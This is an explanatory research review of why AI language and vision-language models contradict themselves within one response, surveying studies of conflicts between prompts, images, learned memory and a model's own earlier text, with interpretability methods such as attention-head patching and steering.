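# Self-contradiction within a single AI response as a sign of competing sources of evidence

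## What self-contradiction is and where a model's evidence comes from

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, predicting each piece from everything that comes before it. Many of these models accept images as well as text. A single response sometimes contains two statements that cannot both be true. Asked to count the circles in a picture, a model may write that there are six, then list three on the left and four on the right, for a total of seven, without taking back either number.

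This is a self-contradiction because the response contains two statements that cannot both be true and does not withdraw either. A reader who has never seen the picture can tell that at least one of the numbers is wrong, but the text alone cannot establish why. In some cases, the model may have had two sources of evidence that supported different numbers, perhaps the picture and a learned expectation about how such pictures look, and begun to write without resolving the conflict. A slip in counting could produce exactly the same text.

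### What counts as a contradiction

The circles come from grading instructions that Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote for an automated judge in *Beyond Correctness*. The instructions define self-contradiction strictly. The judge must point to two specific passages about the same object, quantity or conclusion, under the same conditions and the same way of measuring. The passages must be incompatible, and the response must end without retracting either one.

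Wang and colleagues list four forms of self-contradiction. A response may give two different final conclusions, such as identifying an ancient bronze as one type of vessel at the start and another at the end. It may give one object two incompatible attributes, such as calling a block in a sliding puzzle horizontal and later vertical. It may give one quantity two different values. Or it may derive x = 3, confirm the value by substitution, and then give x = 5 as the final answer.

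Several kinds of text resemble self-contradiction but fall outside the definition. In an explicit revision, a later statement marks an earlier one in the same response as wrong, which leaves the reader with a single answer. A hedge such as "probably late Shang, though early Western Zhou is possible" contains two dates but asserts neither outright. A response can also give different results under different assumptions, or place an object on the viewer's left and on its own right, without contradicting itself. A response that gives the same wrong answer throughout is wrong but consistent. These distinctions don't identify what caused the text. An explicit revision might come from the same internal conflict as a self-contradiction, except that the model wrote "wait, that is wrong" between the two statements.

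Disagreement between separate responses is different from self-contradiction within one response. *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, a survey by Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), describes a test in which GPT-4 was inconsistent on 13% of commonsense questions when researchers reworded them. Each of those answers could have been coherent by itself. Contradictions can also occur across a conversation. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) studies a game of twenty questions in which the model secretly picks a target and answers yes or no. It distinguishes answers that logically exclude each other from cases where the hidden target drifts while all the visible answers remain consistent. Coherent text therefore doesn't prove that the model's internal state was stable.

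### How often models contradict themselves

Wang and colleagues assembled 2,415 pairs of images and questions. Nearly half test visual perception; the rest involve reading text and charts or reasoning with background knowledge. They ran 25 models on all the pairs in two modes. In thinking mode, a model writes a reasoning trace before its final answer; in non-thinking mode, it answers directly. Another model, Seed-2.0-Pro, examined the image and the final response and marked contradictions and three other faults. It did not grade reasoning traces that were returned separately from the response.

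Over the 50 combinations of model and mode, the judge found contradictions in 2.74% of responses on average. The spread was enormous.

| Model | Non-thinking mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 26.87% | 34.49% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 9.83% | 1.08% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 7.62% | 3.11% |
| Seed-2.1-Pro | 1.25% | 0.05% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.18% | 0.44% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.75% | 0.14% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.66% | 0.17% |
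| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.37% | 1.09% |

The smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, accounts for almost half of the total, and without it the mean falls to about 1.6%. Wang and colleagues deliberately chose questions that tend to provoke bad responses, so none of these figures are rates for everyday use.

The judge also makes many mistakes when detecting self-contradiction. In a separate set of 2,500 responses, human annotators found contradictions in only 53.7% of those the judge had marked as contradictory. Its F1 score, which combines that figure with the share of real contradictions it caught, was 62.5%. Errors of this size cannot explain the large gap between Qwen3.5-0.8B and GPT-5.5, but they could easily explain the order of the models near the bottom of the table, where 0.14% amounts to three or four responses.

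A counting rule further complicates the comparison between thinking and non-thinking modes. When a final response contains leaked reasoning, such as visible second thoughts, the judge counts any contradiction inside that passage as leakage rather than as self-contradiction. Leaked reasoning is far more common in non-thinking responses. It appeared in 42% of Kimi-K2.5's, so the model's unusually low self-contradiction rate in that mode may be due more to the rule than to coherence.

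Rewarding correct answers does not seem to fix the problem. Wang and colleagues trained two Qwen3-VL models with a reward for correctness alone, and contradictions in the non-thinking mode rose slightly, from 12.96% to 13.83% in the 4B model and from 9.65% to 9.91% in the 8B model. With a small added penalty for all four faults, the rate was 11.01% in the 4B model and 10.85% in the 8B model, so only the smaller model improved. Given the judge's accuracy, changes this small are weak evidence in either direction.

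### Four sources of evidence

An evidence source is anything that can support an answer: the prompt, an image, parametric memory, or text the model has already written. Parametric memory is what a model learned in training and stores in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A model's prior is the answer it would give without the image or document in question.

A model's priors can be strong, even on contested questions. *MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) tested a range of leading models on contested public questions with no supporting documents. In 222 of 575 combinations of model and question, the model took the same side at least 95% of the time. When human-written arguments were added to the prompt, the models changed position on many of the questions, so both prompt and memory affected the answers. The arguments sometimes had the opposite of the expected effect. After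 reading one-sided arguments against a TikTok ban, Llama 3.1 8B shifted 12.2% towards supporting it.

Images can override priors in a similar way. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) tested five vision-language models on general-knowledge questions paired with pictures altered to contradict that knowledge. Accuracy fell from 86–96% without a conflict to between 17.7% and 55.7% with one, as the models reported what the picture showed.

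The model's own earlier text is the least obvious source of evidence, but probably the most important for self-contradiction, because the first statement is already there when the model writes the second. Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) tested its influence directly in *Seeing Is Not Checking*. For ten reasoning models, they planted one false sentence about the image at the start of the reasoning trace and let the model continue. In one case, Kimi-VL-A3B had correctly identified a cap as black, but it answered red when given the same image with a planted sentence to the contrary.

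Lyu and colleagues scored only questions that each model answered correctly both unaided and with a true sentence planted in the same place. On photographs of ordinary scenes, accuracy was 94% with a planted sentence that had no factual content and 50% with a false one. Models adopted the false claim in 46% of cases. Uncertainty about the picture does not explain this, because recovery was only 47.5% even on questions that a model had answered with a probability above 0.99. When the researchers replaced the image with a written description containing the same fact, recovery rose to 86%. Models also recovered more often on charts (69%) and rendered mathematics problems (78%).

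Moving the false sentence from the trace into the user's prompt helped some models and hurt others. This is a reason to treat a model's own text as a separate source from the prompt, even though the model receives both as text. The experiment is limited because the model might never have written the sentence that researchers inserted, and that sentence could influence the model differently from one it wrote itself.

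### Three kinds of knowledge conflict

A knowledge conflict is a case in which two evidence sources support incompatible answers. Xu and colleagues divide such conflicts into three kinds, and later work such as *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) still uses the division:

- Context against memory: a document in the prompt names one capital city and the model learned another.
- Context against context: two retrieved documents disagree.
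- Memory against memory: training left the model with two incompatible versions of a fact.

The scheme comes from work on question answering with text, but it can be extended to the other sources. A clash between a picture and a learned expectation is a conflict between context and memory. If the picture instead clashes with a sentence already in the response, the conflict is between two parts of the context, though the model wrote one of them.

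Some of the "conflicts" described in published research are not contradictions. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, sort disagreements between documents into six types: misinformation, faulty inference, change over time, different perspectives, different levels of detail, and ambiguous names. Two documents with different levels of detail can both be right, as when one diagnoses a broad syndrome and the other names the specific germ behind it. Two documents about different people who share a name can also both be right. Such cases are hard for a model to summarise, but they are not knowledge conflicts in the sense used here, and a response that repeated both documents would not contradict itself.

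Conflicts within a model's memory are harder to use as evidence. Xu and colleagues recognise them mainly by a symptom, different answers to differently worded versions of one question, and count random variation in how models pick words among the causes. That approach is reasonable for a survey, but it is circular as evidence here, because inconsistent output cannot both define an internal conflict and prove that one exists.

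Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, avoided this circularity by creating the conflict themselves. They wrote short biographies of 2,000 invented people and trained language models on them. For half of these people, the training data contained two biographies that differed in a single fact, such as the university. The researchers therefore knew in advance that a prompt like "Niels Cavalli studies at University of" had two learned continuations.

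Reports differ on how often models face real conflicts in ordinary use. *ConflictScore* (2026) cites a finding that the evidence retrieved for 25% of open-domain questions is contradictory, even when the question is unambiguous. But Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, reports that knowledge conflicts are rare in retrieved documents and that artificial test sets exaggerate their importance. The two may be counting different things, since the 25% figure is about documents that contradict each other, while Augenstein's lecture deals chiefly with documents that contradict the model's memory.

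### How a model picks an answer, and how researchers look inside

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Software then selects one token, often at random according to those probabilities, and adds it to the end of the text. The model repeats the computation on the longer text.

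The margin is the logit of one candidate answer minus the logit of its rival. At the standard sampling temperature, a margin of m makes the first answer e^m times as likely as the second. A margin of 2 gives odds of about seven to one, or 88% against 12% if no other answer is possible. Two separate responses to the same question would then disagree about one time in five (2 × 0.88 × 0.12), even though the model is the same. This calculation doesn't apply to two statements within one response, because the first is part of the input when the model writes the second, and it usually shifts the margin.

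A stack of layers produces the logits. At each token position, the model keeps a vector, or list of numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Components called attention heads copy information from earlier positions to the current one, which is how a document, an image or an earlier sentence can affect the next word. When sources disagree, some part of this computation determines which one the answer follows, a process called arbitration in this report.

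Two common tools read the model's activations without changing them. The logit lens converts the residual stream at an intermediate layer into token scores, as though the model stopped there. Pham and colleagues used it to compare a model trained on the conflicting biographies with the same model trained on a clean set. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, certainty rose similarly in both versions until about layer 40. The clean model's predictions then became nearly certain, while the conflicted model's probability spread back out over competing answers.

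A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a property from a model's activations. Using this kind of method, Yang and colleagues found that the internal states of Llama 3.1 8B differ recognisably when the documents in its prompt conflict. Researchers often score probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing. A good score shows that the information is present, but it is little evidence of whether the model uses it. Xu and colleagues describe a study in which a probe's accuracy differed by 40% from that of the same model's written answers.

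To learn what causes what, researchers have to intervene:

- Activation patching replaces activations in one run with those from another and checks whether the output changes. Pham and colleagues took activations from a prompt about a different person who had attended one of the two universities. Patching the most effective single attention layer of GPT-2 XL flipped the answer in 23.5% of cases, so that layer matters but does not settle the conflict by itself.
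- Ablation removes a component's contribution, for example by setting it to zero.
- Steering adds a vector to the activations to push behaviour in a chosen direction. Yang and colleagues averaged the activations that a model produced when it read each document alone, then nudged it towards that average when it read them together. Its summaries became more balanced, and its accuracy on questions with a single right answer went up.

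### The hypothesis in three links

The explanation suggested for the circles makes three separate claims, any of which can be false when the others are true:

1. Two evidence sources support different answers inside the model.
2. The conflict survives the first answer. After the model has written "six", something in it still supports "seven".
3. The surviving conflict causes the later, incompatible sentence.

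The biography experiments support the first claim for facts planted in training. They end at a single answer, so they cannot show what happens afterwards to the fact the model didn't give. The planted-sentence experiments of Lyu and colleagues come closer to supporting the second claim. In about half of the cases, the answer still followed the picture after a false sentence was planted in the trace, so a written statement does not always override the evidence against it. In nearly as many cases, the answer followed the false sentence, which would make the response wrong but coherent. Even when the answer followed the picture, the response did not necessarily contradict itself, because the model may have retracted the false sentence before answering.

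The third claim is the hardest to establish, because contradictions can also come from chance in token sampling, a slip in counting or reasoning, losing track of a long text, or training that rewards a final answer regardless of what precedes it. To tell these causes apart, a researcher would take a contradictory response that a model wrote without being prompted to contradict itself, weaken one suspected source by patching or ablation, and check whether the later sentence then agrees with the earlier one. An equally large disturbance elsewhere in the model should leave the contradiction in place. No known study has run this test on ordinary contradictory sentences.

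## How a language model chooses between its prompt and its memory

The simplest way to create a knowledge conflict is to put one false sentence in a prompt. For example, the prompt "The capital of France is London. Q: What is the capital of France? A:" supports London, while the model's parametric memory supports Paris. Researchers have studied prompts like this closely since 2023, mainly to make models follow documents more faithfully or resist false ones. Almost all of their experiments stop at the first answer, so they mainly provide evidence about the first link of the hypothesis, that two sources support different answers inside the model.

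### From the false sentence to the answer

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, followed a nearly identical prompt, with Rome as the false capital, through two early open models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They switched off parts of each model, or stopped the last position in the prompt from attending to particular words, and measured how the probability of the answer changed. They describe three stages:

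1. In the early layers, feed-forward blocks, which process each token position separately, add associated information to words such as "France".
2. Attention heads then bring the question to the last position, where the model will predict the next word. The relation ("capital of") arrives first, followed by the subject ("France").
3. In the later layers, some heads read the position of "France" and add support for the true capital. Others read the position of the false city and add support for that.

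Blocking attention to single words showed where each answer comes from. When GPT-2 XL was answering from memory, blocking attention from the prompt's last position to the false city raised the probability of the true capital, while blocking attention to the country's name in the false sentence lowered it. The sentence "The capital of France is London" therefore supports both answers, because its last word supplies London and its mention of France helps the model recall Paris.

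*Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) looks more closely at how GPT-2 small recalls facts. Attention head L9H8 carries the country's name to the last position and converts it to the capital along the way. The head's weights produce some capital cities even when given only a country's basic input vector. Head L10H0 also carries the name but has no built-in mapping from countries to capitals. It is active in many tasks, including ones that depend entirely on the prompt.

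### Adding up the scores

Because every component adds to the residual stream, a word's logit is a sum, apart from a rescaling step at the end, and researchers can estimate how much each component contributed. The margin is a sum too:

m = Σ (what a component adds to London's logit − what it adds to Paris's logit)

If all the components together give London a logit of 15 and Paris a logit of 14, and no other word is a candidate, London leads by 1 and has a probability of 1/(1 + e^−1), or 73%. An extra head that lowers London's logit by 2 puts Paris ahead by 1, so Paris now has the 73% probability, although the head added no information about France. A model can choose between two sources this way without any component that compares them and picks one.

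### The early circuit studies

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, made 62,992 false prompts by pairing each of 248 countries with the other countries' capitals. They ran the prompts through GPT-2 and Pythia, a family of open models whose training text is public. In Pythia-1.4b, they calculated how much each of the 384 attention heads raised the logit of the city the model had learned relative to that of the city in the prompt, or the reverse. They called heads that raise the learned answer *memory heads*. Heads that raise the prompt's answer are now usually called *context heads*.

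Rescaling a single memory head greatly changed how often Pythia-1.4b followed a false prompt. The model originally followed the prompt 26% of the time and answered from memory 43% of the time, with the remaining answers matching neither. When Yu and colleagues multiplied the head's value vectors by −0.7, the model followed the prompt 86% of the time and answered from memory 4% of the time. This change probably overstates what the head normally contributes, because a negative factor reverses the head's effect instead of just removing it. Amplifying the same head had a much smaller effect, raising answers from memory only to 50%.

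The head is also somewhat specialized for geography, as its weights promote place names. When Yu and colleagues applied the same rescaling to CounterFact, a collection of facts from many domains, the model produced each candidate answer less often and invalid answers more often.

Jin and colleagues found a more general set of heads. To score a head, they replaced its activation with one from a corrupted prompt, held all the other heads fixed, and measured the change in the gap between the two answers. They then removed the heads that worked against the source they wanted the model to use. Across eight models with up to 13 billion parameters, this raised the average share of answers that came from memory from 49.7% to 93.7%. Removing a different set raised the share that came from the prompt from 50.3% to 88.8%. Instructing the model to use one source was less reliable. Telling GPT-2 XL to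 answer from memory lowered its use of memory from 59.2% to 12.5%.

The heads found using questions about capitals also worked on other relations, though less well. In GPT-2 XL, removing them raised the share of answers based on memory from 42.2% to 74.4% on questions about official languages, but only from 37.2% to 50.9% on questions about countries.

In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) found evidence that heads don't simply divide into one group that recalls and another that copies. They used 10,000 prompts of the form "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". In GPT-2 small, the copied answer scored higher than the fact in 96% of them. Two heads in the last two layers accounted for about 70% of the heads' total contribution in favour of the fact. But these heads attended mainly to the word "Google" and lowered its logit, while doing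 little to raise Apple's. In the example about France, a model may answer Paris largely because some heads lower London's logit.

They multiplied these two heads' attention to the false word by five. This changed only two of the model's 33,264 attention values but raised the share of cases in which the fact won from 4% to 50%. Removing both heads lowered that share from 4.13% to 0.65%. In Pythia-6.9B, changing three attention values raised it from 30% to 50%.

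Ortu and colleagues also followed the logits of the two answers through the layers of GPT-2 small. Both rose from below 1 to around 15, and the copied answer began to pull ahead after the fifth layer. The model gave the copied answer a higher score without erasing the other one. This is weak support for the second link of the hypothesis, that a conflict survives the first answer, because logits are meaningful only relative to each other and those of many other company names may also have risen.

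### Heads that change sides

The neat division of labour that these studies suggested has not held up well in newer models. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced the main results on GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B but found that heads were much less specialised in Llama 3.1 8B. There was a hint of this even in GPT-2 small, where L10H0, one of the heads that carries the country's name during recall, has the same label as a head that Ortu and colleagues found strongly promotes the copied answer.

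Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, tested whether attention heads have the same effect when the prompt changes. They compared a single false sentence with a coherent paragraph arguing for the same false answer. In Gemma-2b, a small Google model, they picked the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the prompt's answer in the single-sentence case, by 0.11 to 0.18 each. With the coherent paragraph, removing two of these heads lowered that probability instead, by 0.17 and 0.13.

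Combining interventions was also unreliable. With the coherent paragraph, the target answer from memory started at a probability of 0.03. Intervening on the most useful head raised it to 0.12, and intervening on the top three raised it to 0.24, but intervening on the top ten raised it only to 0.14. Each head reads a residual stream that earlier heads have written to, so changing an early head changes the input of every later one. We therefore can't use a score measured with one head removed to predict what that head will do when nine others are also removed.

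Li and colleagues also show mathematically how one head can serve both sources. They build a two-layer model that can do two tasks, copying a word from the prompt and recalling a stored fact. One head in its second layer does both. It attends to the word to be copied with strength C₁ and to the subject with strength C₂. It writes the copied answer with weight C₃ and the stored answer with weight C₄. When a prompt triggers both tasks, the model gives the stored answer if

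e^C₁ · C₃ < e^C₂ · C₄

and the copied answer otherwise. Attention enters through an exponential, so a small shift in where the head looks can outweigh a large difference in how strongly it stores a fact. If C₁ is greater than C₂ by 1, the head must write Paris about 2.7 times as strongly as London for Paris to win. In a simplified setting, they prove that ordinary training produces a head of this kind.

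Researchers can still steer a model whose heads switch roles. Li and colleagues ran the model twice, recorded the outputs of a few reliable heads during the first run, and added scaled copies of those outputs during the second. Averaged over six kinds of fact, Gemma-2b's accuracy when the prompt contained a coherent false paragraph rose from 0.2% to 73.4%. Jin and colleagues' method, which prunes heads, reached 42.4%. So the internal competition is real and researchers can influence it, but the label "memory head" describes what a head does on a particular kind of prompt and may not fit the same head on another.

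Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, repeated the experiment of Yu and colleagues on 31 models from four families, with up to 32 billion parameters. They didn't intervene on heads, but their measurements of behaviour fit the idea that the outcome depends on the prompt. After the same false sentence, Qwen3-14B gave the memorised capital 0.0% of the time with the usual question-and-answer format and 95.0% of the time when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of France is" (and likewise for other countries).

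Irrelevant text could matter nearly as much. A 128-token passage about plant cells, placed between the false sentence and the question, raised Pythia-2.8B's rate of following the prompt from 29% to 93%. In one of the Ministral models, the same kind of passage lowered that rate by 38.8 percentage points. The only addition with a consistent effect was a coherent passage supporting the false claim, which raised the rate in all 31 models. Every model received raw text without chat formatting, and most results come from answers of at most ten tokens, so the exact rates may not carry over to chat assistants.

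A model sometimes repeats a false answer from its prompt because it hasn't learned the correct one. Fouilhé and colleagues also asked the questions without a false sentence in the prompt, and found that GPT-2 and the Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters could not name the author of any book in the test set. When these models repeat a false author, there is little or no learned answer for the prompt to override. Questions about capitals are a better test of whether the prompt overrides memory, because models above about 1.4 billion parameters could name at least 85% of them.

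### Two answers in memory

The biography experiments of Pham and colleagues show that a conflict can arise without a prompt. They saw a late split between answers in GPT-2 XL, and also in Llama-3.2-1B, OPT-2.7B and Qwen3-4B. This resembles the prompt conflicts studied by Fouilhé and colleagues, in which the two answers separated decisively only in the second half of the network.

Patching thirty heads chosen from across the layers flipped GPT-2 XL's answer in 77.2% of cases, more than three times the rate for patching its best single attention layer. The heads that contributed most differed from case to case. When Pham and colleagues patched only the heads that ranked among the top contributors in at least half of all cases, the answer flipped in 4.7% of cases for GPT-2 XL and 51.5% for Qwen3-4B.

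They conclude that a universal circuit for resolving conflicts is unlikely. Separate circuits probably retrieve the two facts, and the prompt determines which gives the stronger signal. They acknowledge that their search was coarse, and it could have missed a shared circuit that uses different heads in different cases. Still, the result matches the arithmetic of the margin, in which the two signals add up and no separate mechanism has to choose between them.

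Real facts were harder to flip than invented ones. For this comparison, the researchers took activations from a twin model that had not seen the conflicting texts. Patching OPT-2.7B's best layer flipped 66.5% of answers about invented people but only 30.3% of answers about real subjects. Fewer heads supported only one of the two answers when the subject was real, about 7 per case compared with 14 for invented people. Both answers about a real subject had probably appeared many times in the model's original training data, in uncontrolled contexts. Attributing one sentence in an ordinary response to one internal source is therefore likely to be harder than the experiments with invented people suggest.

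### What tips the choice

Yu and colleagues counted how often each country and city appeared in Pythia's training text. They found that models gave the memorised capital more often when either the country or the false city in the prompt was common. Beijing was therefore harder to pass off as another country's capital than Palikir, the capital of Micronesia. Ortu and colleagues found that models gave the true answer more often when it was close in meaning to the false one. France and London are both very common words, and London is closely related to Paris, so the example favours memory about as much as any could.

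Fouilhé and colleagues report that larger models tend to rely more on memory, although the trend varies a lot between model families. They confirmed the effect of a country's frequency in only 17 of their 31 models, and it disappeared in Qwen3-32B. One possible reason is that models trained on far more text memorize even rare facts well. Another is that the researchers had to estimate frequency from general word counts, because most models' training data is secret.

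*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested the effect of familiarity in larger commercial and open-weight models. It used 450 questions, mostly about creative works, and divided their subjects into three groups by monthly Wikipedia page views. When a false statement simply preceded the question, familiarity made little difference to most of the models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the statement 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%.

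The effect appeared when the model had already answered. Jeripity Venkata put the model's own answer into the conversation as its previous turn, then presented the false statement and asked again. The first two columns of numbers below show how often the model switched to the false answer. The last column comes from a separate test on 100 of the questions. That test left out the earlier answer, and its prompt told the model to use its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors.

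| Model | Obscure subjects | Famous subjects | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |

In a regression, each unit of log page views reduced the odds of following the false statement by 31% to 40%, depending on the model. If the logarithm is natural, as the effect sizes suggest, a unit is a 2.7-fold increase in views. The coefficients, −0.38 to −0.50, are changes in log-odds, the same unit as the margin. For Llama, the fall from 84.6% to 53.8% is a drop in log-odds from about 1.7 to 0.15. These log-odds are not margins for any single question, because the models ran at temperature zero, where software always picks the top-scoring word. The percentages therefore count the questions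 that fell on each side and don't measure how close each one was.

The gradient is weakest for Gemini, and it disappears under some ways of counting hedged answers. But Gemini could answer against the document when instructed to, so its flat profile in the first two columns seems to come from a tendency to follow the user's text rather than an inability to recall the fact. When the prompt instead instructed the models to use only the document, all five followed the document essentially every time. The instruction changed the answers more than anything else the study varied.

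The plausibility of the false claim also matters, but its effect depends on the task. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) began by asking each of six models the same question in several wordings to identify what it believed. They then supplied passages that agreed with the belief, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it absurdly. One question was about the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. If a model believes a boulder caused them, a plausible contradiction is that Mars's gravity did, and an absurd one is that a dance party did.

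The researchers told GPT-5.2 to ignore the passage and answer from its own knowledge. It scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with that knowledge, 33.7% when the passage contradicted it plausibly, and 71.8% when the contradiction was absurd. Plausible contradictions often swayed its answers despite the instruction. When models had to answer only from the passage, they did worse with contradictory passages than with ones that matched their knowledge, and plausible claims had no clear advantage over absurd ones. A conflict made little difference when models only had to copy out the right sentence.

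Together, these results make it hard to say that a model relies more on its prompt or its memory in general. The margin between the two depends on the question, its wording, and the point in the text where the model answers. This is the most useful finding in this literature for understanding self-contradiction, because a response that answers a question twice does so at two different points, where the margin can differ.

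### Why a second statement is not a fresh draw

Suppose a response states the capital of France three times, and each statement is an independent draw between the same two answers with the same margin m. The leading answer would have probability p = 1/(1 + e^−m) in each draw. All three statements would agree with probability p³ + (1 − p)³, so both answers would appear with probability 3p(1 − p). That probability is 59% at a margin of 1 and 5% at a margin of 4, so under these assumptions the rate of contradiction would directly measure how close the two answers were.

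But the draws aren't independent, because the first answer becomes part of the context. If the model writes "London", the word is now in both the prompt and the response, and the heads that copy can copy it from either place. Fouilhé and colleagues ran a similar test by repeating the false sentence before the question. With one extra copy, Pythia models of every size followed the prompt 85% to 97% of the time. Sun and colleagues likewise found that repeating a passage increased reliance on it at least as much as adding an explanation did, and that the remaining errors favoured whichever answer appeared more often.

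Writing "Paris" first would also affect how the model chooses between its prompt and its memory. Jin and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL a true sentence about a capital followed by a false one. The model's answer agreed with its memory 97.6% of the time, but it copied the capital from the true sentence instead of recalling it from the country's name. A model may therefore recall an answer from memory the first time and copy it from its own text the second time. This makes it harder to trace two contradictory statements to two sources, since the sources do not stay separate once the model has begun to write.

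In all of these tests, the researchers supplied the repeated text. Jeripity Venkata's experiment is closer to the real situation because it used the model's own answer. GPT-5.5 switched to the false answer 98.2% of the time when the user's message reported what the model had said, and 84.0% of the time when the answer appeared in the conversation as the model's own turn. Claude and DeepSeek showed a similar drop, but Llama didn't. The comparison is flawed because the version with a separate turn also included a statement that a new source disagreed, which may have made the model more cautious.

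A small calculation shows how much this could matter. It assumes that each time the model writes an answer, the margin moves by 3 in that answer's favour. This figure is invented for illustration, and none of these studies measured it. The last two columns give the chance that both answers appear among three statements.

| Starting margin | Probability of leading answer | Independent draws | Each answer adds 3 |
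|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 75% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 73% | 59% | 4.7% |
| 2 | 88% | 31% | 4.0% |
| 4 | 98% | 5% | 1.5% |

With this much self-copying, a model that starts out evenly split contradicts itself only 5% of the time, so consistency would be poor evidence that the model was ever sure. At a starting margin of 1, it would give the less likely answer all three times in 24% of responses, compared with 2% if the three answers were independent. The real influence of earlier text surely varies. When Lyu and colleagues planted a false sentence in models' own reasoning, the models adopted it in only about half of the cases.

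Both answers can also appear without random sampling. At temperature zero, a fixed margin would produce the same answer every time, however small the margin was, so a contradiction requires the margin to change sign between one statement and the next. The results on wording suggest that a change in phrasing could cause this. Qwen3-14B followed the false sentence when the prompt ended in "A:" and answered from memory when it ended in "Of course, the capital of France is", and a long response could easily contain both kinds of phrase. However, Fouilhé and colleagues tried each wording in a separate prompt, so the model's first answer was never in the prompt when it gave the second.

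## How a vision-language model chooses between an image and its expectations

A picture can contradict a model's parametric memory, just as a false sentence in the prompt can. One test image shows a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder. A model asked what is on the pirate's shoulder without seeing the image is likely to answer "parrot", because pirates in stories usually have parrots. With the image, the model has evidence for "eagle", but its prior supports "parrot". If it still answers "parrot", it is following its prior over the image, which is called prior override.

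In *Believing Is Seeing*, Vankadaru and DuTell (2026) used this pirate and many similar pictures to study how eleven open models choose between an image and their expectations. The models come from eight architectures, which differ mainly in how information from the picture enters the language model. The researchers set pass criteria for 19 tests before running them. Two tests passed on every model, seven failed, seven gave mixed results across models, and three could not be completed. Several of the failures limit what can be concluded from the successful results.

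### How often the image wins

Vankadaru and DuTell assembled 2,320 conflicts from several collections of pictures. Most of their results come from one collection, which Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) built in *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* to extend their earlier work on text prompts to images. It pairs 500 unusual scenes with unfinished sentences, such as a wolf howling at the sun with "The wolf is howling at the". Vankadaru and DuTell kept a picture for a given model only if the model gave the prior's answer without it, which left about 400 conflicts per model. They then measured the margin, which is the logit of the image's answer minus the logit of the prior's answer (for example, "eagle" minus "parrot"), so a positive margin favours the image.

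The open models followed the image in 64% to 82% of conflicts, depending on the model. In three LLaVA models, replacing the picture with a blank gray image eliminated at least 90% of these choices, so the wording of the sentences cannot explain them. Three commercial models followed the image even more often. The table shows these three and six of the open models. Its weights a and b measure how strongly the clarity of the image and the strength of the prior, respectively, affected the outcome.

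| Model | Image wins | Clarity weight (a) | Prior weight (b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emu3-Chat | 64.1% | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Fuyu-8B | 67.5% | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 73.4% | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 73.6% | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 79.8% | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 80.6% | 0.16 | 0.09* |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90.1% | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 92.0% | 0.18 | 0.07* |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 95.1% | 0.18 | 0.11* |

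\* The 95% confidence interval includes zero.

*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on images of everyday objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue banana. The models gave the colour in the image, rather than the object's usual colour, in 58% to 96% of cases.

Models can do far worse when the altered detail is harder to see. *Vision Language Models Are Biased* tested counting on altered versions of familiar things, such as an Adidas-style logo with a fourth stripe, and found an average accuracy of 17%. Counting is difficult for these models anyway, so some of those errors may come from failures of vision rather than from expectations overriding the image.

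### Clarity and the strength of the prior

To find out what decides the contest, Vankadaru and DuTell blurred the pictures or added noise in graded amounts. They measured the strength of each prior as the model's margin in favour of "parrot" when it had no picture. They then fitted one equation to each model:

log-odds(image wins) = a · log τ − b · π + c

Here τ is the clarity of the image, which equals 1 for an untouched picture and 1/(1 + σ²) for one blurred by σ pixels. The strength of the prior relative to the average is π, and c is a constant.

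With the weights for LLaVA-1.5, a blur of 8 pixels lowers the log-odds that the model follows the image by about 1.3 if the logarithm is natural. If the model would follow a clear image 73% of the time, it would follow the blurred one 43% of the time. A prior one logit stronger lowers the log-odds by 0.22, which reduces 73% to 69%. The blur therefore has the same effect as a prior nearly six logits stronger.

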